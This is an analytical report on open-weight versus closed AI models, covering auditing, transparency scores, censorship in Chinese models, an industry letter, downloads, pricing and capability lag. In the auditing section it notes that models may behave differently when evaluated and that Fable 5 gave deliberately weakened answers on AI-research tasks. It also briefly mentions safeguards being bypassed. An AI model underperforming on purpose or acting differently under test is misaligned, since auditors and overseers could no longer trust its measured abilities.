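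Standard connections probably give a business that only writes prompts most of the protection it needs, because it can switch to another closed model by editing and retesting those prompts. They protect a business that has fine-tuned a model much less, because the results of that training are stored in the model's weights, which a protocol can't transfer if the vendor holds them.

### Inspection and reproducible research

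Advocates argue that reliable research on AI needs open weights. Scientists need to be able to repeat an experiment on the same model, and some questions require examining its internal workings. They can do both with downloaded weights, but with a closed model they depend on the developer's cooperation.

Tan and colleagues write that a company that gives outside auditors API access may monitor their work and can revoke the access. The auditors often cannot confirm which version they are testing, whether it matches the one customers use, or whether it behaves differently during an evaluation. Closed developers may also hide the text a model generates while working through a problem. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, showed users only summaries of that text, while anyone running DeepSeek R1 could read all of it. Under Fable 5's original policy, someone measuring the model's skill at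 AI research might have recorded deliberately weakened answers as its real ability.

Closed labs can answer that auditors need more than a model's weights. A company can give trusted testers early access to a model along with its filters and monitoring, which is the system the public uses. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Downloaded weights would not have let anyone test those filters. However, the company chooses who gets this access, and it may leave out independent researchers who would ask awkward questions.

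### Whether open weights mean transparency

Stanford University (2025) distinguishes releasing weights from being transparent, though advocates often treat the first as a form of the second. It calls a company transparent only if the company discloses significant information about its practices.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. Publishing the weights earns one point. The five open-weight developers averaged about 50 points and the eight closed ones about 35, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the open group led in all three areas. Much of that lead comes from IBM, which scored 95, and without it the open average drops to about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba,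 three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30.

The prominent companies on each side also disclose different things. The table gives the average share of indicators that three of these companies on each side satisfied, calculated from Wan and colleagues' scores for individual topics.

| Topic | DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (open) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|
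| Basic design of the model | 75% | 8% |
| How the company acquired its data | 22% | 22% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 20% | 0% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% | 4% |
| Risks | 13% | 47% |
| Safeguards in the model | 7% | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 10% | 57% |

The open developers disclosed more than the closed ones about how they built their models, but less about the risks and how they try to prevent them. Some of that difference is unavoidable because a developer cannot monitor copies on other people's machines, but open developers could still publish risk assessments. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for, and only IBM released code that lets others train its model.

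The scores partly reflect how much effort each company put into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports scored higher, and the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This exaggerates the decline in openness, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several of the others stricter.

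A researcher who has the weights can study a model's structure and watch its internal calculations, but the weights don't reveal the training data, how the developer filtered it, which answers the developer rewarded, or the results of safety tests. Tan and colleagues add that developers make important safety decisions when they choose the data and pretrain the model, long before outsiders can examine it. Testing shows only how the model responds to the prompts a researcher thinks to try, so it can't rule out behaviour that only an unusual prompt triggers.

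### Political censorship in Chinese models

Political censorship is one training decision that outsiders have detected. Chinese developers can filter what their apps display. Running the weights privately avoids that filter, but the evasions and distortions the model learned in training remain.

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer politically sensitive questions. When Perplexity asked the original model how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, it responded with Chinese government talking points. Later that year, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The center's choice of questions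 is worth checking, because it belongs to a government competing with China. But Perplexity also thought the problem was serious enough to spend money retraining the model.

That retraining was possible because the weights were open, and customers of a closed model with similar biases could not have fixed them this way. But most businesses will never attempt it, and those that do can correct only the distortions they find. Such biases matter far more when a model summarizes news or teaches history than when it sorts invoices.

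### Concentration of power

If a few companies control the most capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. Critics found an example in the limits on Fable 5. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier AI research while weakening the same model for others who tried to do such research. On this view, a leading lab can use its position to get further ahead, and publishing weights prevents that by giving everyone the same tool.

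Tan and colleagues support wider access but doubt that publishing weights will achieve it. They point to the cost of running a large model and to the user feedback that the developer of a popular closed service can collect to improve its next model. When thousands of separate organisations run an open model, that feedback stays scattered among them. Closed labs can also adopt the tools, datasets and evaluations that volunteers produce. Published weights mainly help well-funded universities and companies challenge the leaders.

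Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries more about power concentrated in an authoritarian government. In Anthropic's response to the July letter, he says his main fear is that such a government could build AI stronger than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that the danger is the same whether or not the government publishes its models' weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. That is a reason to restrict chip sales, which he favours, but it doesn't address Howard's complaint about private companies.

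### The July 2026 letter

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published on 24 July 2026, turned these arguments into a case for leaving open models unrestricted. It came as the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese labs, according to Axios. The signatories never mention China. They compare AI with open-source software, which they say now supports most of the internet, and make four main claims:

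- **Access:** Start-ups, universities and public bodies can use advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task.
- **Competition:** Open weights create rivalry among chip makers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among model developers, which lowers costs.
- **Control:** Customers can keep their data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier.
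- **Safety:** Many people can look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while a few closed models would be single points of failure.

The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a legitimate technique. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

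Amodei agrees with the letter on access and customer control, and on competition for at least some uses, but rejects its claims about safety. He thinks it at least as likely that open weights will make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. The letter cites no evidence on either point. Its claim that closed models have weaknesses is better supported, because the Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. But Anthropic could then change the safeguard for everyone, which is an advantage of central control.

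The Next Web likens Anthropic's protest in June to the letter's argument in July. In both cases, the complaint was that restricting one model takes a capability away from law-abiding users while others can still get it elsewhere. This reasoning holds when equally capable models are already available, but it doesn't settle what to do about the first model with a dangerous new ability.

About 25 companies had signed the letter at launch, according to Park's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the number had reached 235 by 2 August. It credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as leading it.

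Most of the signatories would benefit commercially from what they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, which people need to run any model, free or not. Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centres. Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open-weight models they did not have to train, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that would pay less for AI. Meta and Mistral publish their own models.

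Google and OpenAI had less obvious reasons for signing the letter, since both earn their money from closed models. They signed after the launch, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. Both also publish smaller open-weight models, and they gave up little by signing because the letter contains no request for companies to release their best models. The signatories' interests explain why so much of a letter about risk is about markets, though they don't make its claims wrong.

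### Dean Ball's objection

A week before the letter appeared, Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, attacked the idea of a world dominated by open-weight models, though he did not call for a ban on them. He had also criticised closed labs. In June, when he was at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, he wrote that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" of Fable 5 made it more plausible that labs were using safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

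Ball's argument, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, is that companies spend enormous sums on frontier models because they expect to sell access to them. If competitors give away models that are nearly as good, customers will pay less, and investors will stop funding the next generation. The state would then have to provide AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape". As evidence, he says that when he worked in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

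Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, agrees in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that strong open models cut the closed labs' profit margins and make it harder for them to raise money, which will slow the arrival of the most powerful AI. But he thinks this is good because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities and reduces the power of any one company, while cheaper models spread AI through the rest of the economy. He doesn't expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He also wants the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones catch up, so his position is closer to Ball's than it first appears.

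The second half of Ball's argument is weaker, because companies can make money from a model they give away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution tells Scientific American that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access to Kimi K3 after others begin hosting it. Three days after unveiling the model, Moonshot had so many customers that it stopped accepting new subscriptions. That shows strong demand, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so it is weak evidence of how much business the company would keep once rivals could offer the same model. Chip makers and cloud companies also have reasons to fund free models, which create demand for what they sell.

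Tan and colleagues want governments to support AI the way they support libraries and highways, with universities, nonprofits and private companies taking part rather than a state monopoly. O'Reilly describes an existing example, Current AI, a partnership building an AI product entirely from open-source parts. Its backers include the French government, Google DeepMind, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation, and it has received about $400 million of a planned $2.5 billion.

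That is a small sum compared with the cost of competing at the frontier, so Ball's question about who would pay for the most expensive models remains serious. The answer depends on how much revenue open models take from closed ones.

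## How open-weight models gained users and cut prices in 2025

Open-weight models became serious commercial rivals to closed ones in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science at less than a twentieth of the price. Other Chinese labs then released strong models, and by the end of July they had overtaken American developers in total downloads. Closed models lost share more slowly among paying customers.

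### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach with o1 a few months earlier but kept the training method secret and hid o1's working from users. DeepSeek published R1's weights, left the working visible, and explained how it had trained the model.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 showed that a model could learn to reason this way mostly through reinforcement learning. The company started with the base version of V3 and trained it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. Without any worked examples to imitate, this first version, R1-Zero, began writing longer answers and rechecking its own steps for mistakes. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%.

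R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then ran the reinforcement learning again. It collected good answers from the resulting model, added examples of ordinary tasks such as writing, and trained the V3 base model on the combined set of about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek then ran a final round of reinforcement learning.

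DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, for people who couldn't run a model with 671 billion parameters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 24.7 million downloads of the 32-billion-parameter version by May 2026, nearly the same number as for R1.

DeepSeek's low reported costs surprised people as much as its results. The company put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000 and of its base model, V3, at $5.6 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares these figures with Stanford's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage because the V3 figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, and outside analysts doubted the company's claims. GPT-4 was also almost two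 years older than V3, so some of the saving came from general progress in chips and methods.

Customers benefited from DeepSeek's lower prices whether or not they believed the training figures. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. A 10,000-token answer, including the model's reasoning, therefore cost about 2 cents from DeepSeek and 60 cents from OpenAI.

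Investors reacted a few days later, on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a record loss of market value. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell only 1.5%. Nvidia's customers were planning enormous data centres, but they might buy fewer chips if a leading model needed so little computing power. They bought more instead, and Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. People used more tokens because they were cheaper, and reasoning models need many more tokens for each task.

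### From Llama 4 to Amazon Ergo

Until 2025, people who wanted to build on open weights usually started with Meta's Llama. In April Meta released Llama 4, which never caught on. Its smallest version had 109 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one API, fell from 37.4% in January to zero by August. Their data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so people probably still used Llama a little.

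Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of the same month, in sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. A developer could try an idea on a laptop with a small Qwen model and later move to a large one. Qwen had been gaining on Llama since Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and the new models sped this up.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model designed for agents (programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on 28 July, and MiniMax released M2 in October. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic from this period. The resulting paper, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), found that use of open models jumped when models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out, and stayed high in the weeks afterwards. This suggests that customers were building products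 on the models as well as trying them out.

OpenAI responded on 5 August with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It came in two sizes, about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the larger one fits on a single 80 GB data-centre chip. By May 2026 people had downloaded the smaller version 68.3 million times and the larger one 37.8 million times, each more than any other model in its size class.

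Other American developers also introduced open-weight models that autumn. IBM released Granite 4 in October, Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November, and Nvidia announced its Nemotron 3 family on 15 December. Lambert and Brand count about 56 million downloads for all the newer American entrants between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen had 153.6 million in February 2026 alone. Newer Chinese labs were also well behind Qwen, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes the adoption of Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot at the start of 2026 as quite limited.

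Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. The adaptations were fine-tuned versions, compressed copies or conversions for particular chips. These findings come from a Hugging Face report summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

By December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The leading American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and whose weights were released on 1 December. DeepSeek had also released an updated V4.1 Flash in October. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) covers it alongside several new American models under the line "Western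 open models strike back".

### Downloads and derivatives

Lambert and Brand measured the shift from American to Chinese models by tracking about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for the main developers up to July 2025, and since then they have used their own software to record every model's total each day. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

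In March 2025, American models had 177 million downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. European models, which had led when Mistral was new, had 163 million.

Alibaba's Qwen models account for all of China's lead in downloads. They had 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and without them the total would be about 210 million, less than a third of the American figure. Most of Qwen's downloads are of its small models. In February 2026, six Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek leads only among the largest models, with 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters.

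Qwen also became the usual starting point for people making their own models. Lambert and Brand count derivatives, which are fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions that users upload to Hugging Face. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. A derivative is better evidence of interest than a download because it takes work to make. It doesn't prove that anyone uses the result, although Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five downloads or fewer.

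Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, argues that wide adoption of open-weight models helps their developers improve them, which attracts more users. But developers who build on these models can easily switch to others. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, gives the example of Sunflower, a Ugandan model for local languages. Its makers built it on Qwen 3, then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work because Gemma needed less computing power, fitted on phones and could handle speech.

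### Comparing models of different sizes

Small models collect far more downloads than large ones because they cost less to run and programmers often use them in automated tests. To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM = D / C

D is the number of downloads a model has a given number of days after release. C is the cutoff, the tenth-highest download count among popular models of similar size at the same age. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The cutoff for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so its score was 4.8. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at the same age.

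American models look stronger on this metric than in the totals. The larger gpt-oss model scored 20.3 after 180 days, one of the best results in the study, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. The metric can also show fading interest, as with MiniMax M2.1, which scored 4.16 after a week and 0.78 after 90 days. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* now publishes scores for new releases. In September 2026, it rated GLM-5.3 "strong", with a score of 3.39 after seven days.

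However, the scores probably favour recent models. Some of the cutoffs come from models released in 2023 or 2024, when far fewer people downloaded open-weight models, so a new release can beat their early download figures partly because the market has grown.

### How download counts mislead

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. A test program that fetches a small model each time a programmer changes some code can add thousands of downloads, while a company that copies a large model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. The count excludes downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

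This helps explain why very small models get most of the downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, and those with over 100 billion account for only 1%. These figures include many kinds of AI model besides chatbots. Only 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of the downloads.

Download counts for the same site can also vary widely between studies. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) count more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, more than Lambert and Brand count for all Llama models combined up to March 2026. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data for the period before mid-2025, which probably explains much of the difference. Both studies still rank Qwen first. The wider count by Longpre and colleagues also puts China ahead, with 44.2% of downloads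 of popular new models compared with America's 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

Developers' own claims need more care. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that this took six months, while *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, describes it as a running total across all platforms. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 up to that point were about 2.05 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448.

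### What people use

Token counts measure usage better, because every token is part of a request that somebody sent. In the year to November 2025, closed models handled about 70% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Open models' share grew to about a third by the end of that period. Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks.

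DeepSeek was much more prominent in OpenRouter's usage data than in the download figures. Its models processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the year, compared with 5.6 trillion for Qwen and 4.0 trillion for Llama. People who want a large model usually pay a host to run it, so a heavily used model can have few downloads. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and a month later accounted for 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, without a comparable number of downloads.

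The biggest shift in use came after the shift in downloads. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter at three dates and counted the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI separately.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four US labs (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
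| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share hardly changed in the year after R1, then fell by almost two-thirds in six months. Some of the remaining traffic went to other companies' closed models. But by July 2026, Chinese developers made the six most popular models on the service, according to the Chinese journalist 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual, though. Frank Nagle of MIT says the service attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, because its purpose is to let them switch between models. He and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech estimate that it handles about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models. Eastwood describes their study in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*

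OpenRouter's data leaves out everyone who uses the ChatGPT or Claude apps, companies that buy directly from a closed lab or through a large cloud provider, and people who run open models on their own machines. The first two groups almost certainly use far more tokens than the third, so the data probably overstates open models' share of all AI use. In June 2026, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, which hosts websites and apps.

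Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 but brought in nearly 96% of the revenue. Even a large shift in traffic to cheap open models may therefore cost the closed labs little money.

### Which models scientists use

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) studied which language models researchers use by searching 21 million scientific papers for the models' names. Software then identified about 157,000 papers whose authors had used a model in their research rather than only mentioned one. In tests, the software made this distinction correctly 89% of the time.

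Dunivin focused on papers that used a single family of models, because researchers who compare many models will include open ones anyway. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these single-family papers used an open-weight model. GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%, while Qwen's reached 22.0%. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%, so Western open models did not benefit from the trend toward open weights.

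Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for factors such as research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, which gives researchers there a more obvious reason to use open models than the wish for reproducible research. The figures suggest that reproducibility is not the main reason for the growth.

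### How hosts push down the price

The developer of a closed model sets its price, even when a cloud company also sells it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it, so sellers compete mainly on price, speed and reliability.

Suppose a host rents eight chips for $40 an hour, the rate Hugging Face charges for a set-up that can run Thinking Machines' Inkling. If it has enough customers to generate 20 million tokens an hour, each million tokens costs it $2. A host that charges $6 will lose business to one that charges $5, and hosts can keep undercutting each other until the price is only slightly above $2. A host with better software or cheaper electricity can charge even less. Nagle and Yue compare the result to a commodity market, in which customers pay for the computing power and get the model for free.

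Nagle and Yue found that customers on OpenRouter in 2025 paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Some of that gap exists because closed models were often larger or better, so not all of it was profit for the closed labs.

By 2026 the range of prices had widened, and some open models were no longer cheap. Taboga compares list prices at Kimi K3's launch in July with the cost of putting each model through the same tests, which the research firm Artificial Analysis runs.

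| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

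The cost of running the tests is a better comparison than the price per token, because some models use more tokens to do the same work. Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the tests were only 29% cheaper to run on it. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens in the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest model in the comparison.

Moonshot set K3's price before releasing the weights, when no other company could sell the model. After the release, competition among hosts could lower the price only so far, because such a large model needs so many chips. The cost of those chips also means that fewer companies can afford to offer the model, which weakens competition. Grok 4.5, the cheapest model to test, is closed, which shows that a developer can compete on price without releasing its weights.

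The savings are largest when a cheaper open model is good enough for the job. In a November 2026 report, Hugging Face said open models cost about a tenth as much as the best closed ones for some uses, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, 2026). In one test of web-page design, GLM-5.2, which cost $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, which cost $50. Taboga cites a developer who estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

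The discount is smaller for the most capable open models. In September 2026, Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's.

### Why many customers have not switched

Nagle and Yue calculated what OpenRouter's customers could have saved in 2025. For each closed model, they looked for an open one that cost less and scored at least as well on benchmarks. Switching wherever possible would have cut spending by more than 70% and raised the average score by over 14%. They then applied the percentage saving to an estimate of the whole market, about $35 billion a year, which gave a saving of $25 billion a year.

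That figure is best read as an upper limit. It extrapolates from the behaviour of 1% of the market, and a model with a higher benchmark score may do worse at a particular company's work. It also leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle accepts is a good reason for some companies to keep their current models.

Nagle thinks other reasons come from misunderstandings. Some companies believe that using an open model makes their data public, but they can run the model on their own servers. Others assume that open models perform much worse than they do.

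Another explanation, from Taboga, is that most buyers stay with closed models because they want a finished service. A coding assistant needs software that feeds the model the right files, runs its code and recovers from errors. A chatbot for current events needs a search engine. Banks and hospitals want a supplier that promises to keep the service running, documents how it handles data and accepts legal liability if something goes wrong. Published weights provide none of this. A host or software company can add it to an open model, but the customer then pays for more than computing power.

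A large enough saving can still persuade a company to switch models. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. More often, companies divide their work among several models. According to 龙, the bank UBS found in June 2026 that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method was to send simple tasks to cheap models, including Chinese open ones, and keep the most expensive models for difficult reasoning and important code. The closed labs therefore lose some of their simplest work but keep the work they can charge most for.

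### The market's reaction to Kimi K3

Investors were alarmed again in July 2026, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Over the two days that Taboga examined, the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, the same as after R1, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1%, compared with 3.0% after R1. But the losses fell on different companies. Nvidia dropped only 4.6%, while the Chinese lab Z.ai, which trades under its older name Zhipu, lost 35.1% and MiniMax lost 17.1%.

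Taboga argues that investors drew different conclusions from R1 and K3. R1 suggested that AI might need fewer chips, which was bad for Nvidia. K3 didn't raise that concern, because it used plenty of computing power and cost nearly as much as its American rivals, but it showed that another company could supply a model close to the best. That was worst for Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had been the leading open model, and for MiniMax. Neither has a large business besides its models. Alibaba and Xiaomi also publish open models but make most of their money from other things. Alibaba's shares fell only 0.7%, and Xiaomi's rose 3.9%.

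The evidence for this reading is suggestive at best. Investors were also reacting to company earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 to a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate these effects. Shares in young companies with a single line of business also tend to swing more on any news. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, and their only prices came from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where OpenAI fell 5.0% and Anthropic 1.8%.

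Taboga expects open weights to shift profits within the industry without destroying them, as he says free software did in the 1990s. Free web-server programs helped create the commercial internet, which needed databases and cloud computing that companies could sell. Microsoft first fought the free operating system Linux but later sold it as part of its cloud service. Taboga admits the comparison has limits. Volunteers wrote much of the early free software, while companies spend large sums training open-weight models and publish them for strategic reasons. Firms whose main product became free also suffered losses.

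The closed labs' revenue rose steeply through 2025 and 2026. On OpenRouter, the closed models of the four largest American labs processed nearly forty times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025. The service's total usage grew about a hundredfold over the same period, and other models accounted for more than three-quarters of that growth. Ball's prediction that free models would deprive the frontier labs of money has so far not come true, though nobody knows how much more the labs could have charged without the competition.

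## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Open-weight models can take more business from closed ones if they are nearly as good. In 2026 most estimates placed the best open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, but the gap varies with the test. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a closed model had first reached its score on one popular index only five weeks earlier, but British and American government testers found it far behind at hacking.

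### How researchers calculate a lag

The usual method of measuring the gap is to score many models on the same test, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding into one score. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to score that high was GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so GLM-5.2 was 103 days, or 3.4 months, behind.

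That figure leaves out how far closed models have advanced since. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 when GLM-5.2 appeared, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to reach that score. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, calls this a backward-looking measure. It covers only gaps that open models have already made up, so a sudden advance by a closed lab doesn't change it until an open model catches up.

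The best closed score also rises in jumps, so a difference of a point or two can change the lag considerably. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July 2026. No closed model on the index had scored above 56 until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot unveiled K3, so K3's lag was 37 days. If K3 had scored 55, it would have matched GPT-5.5 from April, and its lag would have been nearly three months.

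The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Because scores are uncertain, it counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from randomly resampled data. This rule favors open models, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's score has to be higher than the closed one's.

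The score gap averaged 8 points over the same period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same data therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index several times a year, which can widen or narrow the gap between open and closed models even when the models stay the same. In April 2026, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported scores of 54 for Kimi K2.6 and 60 for GPT-5.5. In June, the same two models scored 43 and 55 on version 4.1 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), doubling the gap from 6 points to 12. On version 4.3, *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* (Artificial Analysis) reported scores of 34 for GLM-5.2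 and 53 for Fable 5.1.

Scores from different versions can be similar without being comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June, but the same model scored 60 a week later on the new version. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November on version 5.0, which uses yet another set of tests. The similar June and November scores therefore don't show that Anthropic's models failed to improve.

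Version 5.0 came out on 27 October. In early November, shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis also published scores for six fields of work. The models scored include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the end of 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, which came first in every field.

| Field | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and operations | 61 | 58 | 3 |
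| Finance and accounting | 59 | 53 | 6 |
| Medicine and healthcare | 58 | 52 | 6 |
| Law | 58 | 49 | 9 |
| Economics | 62 | 51 | 11 |
| Engineering | 65 | 50 | 15 |

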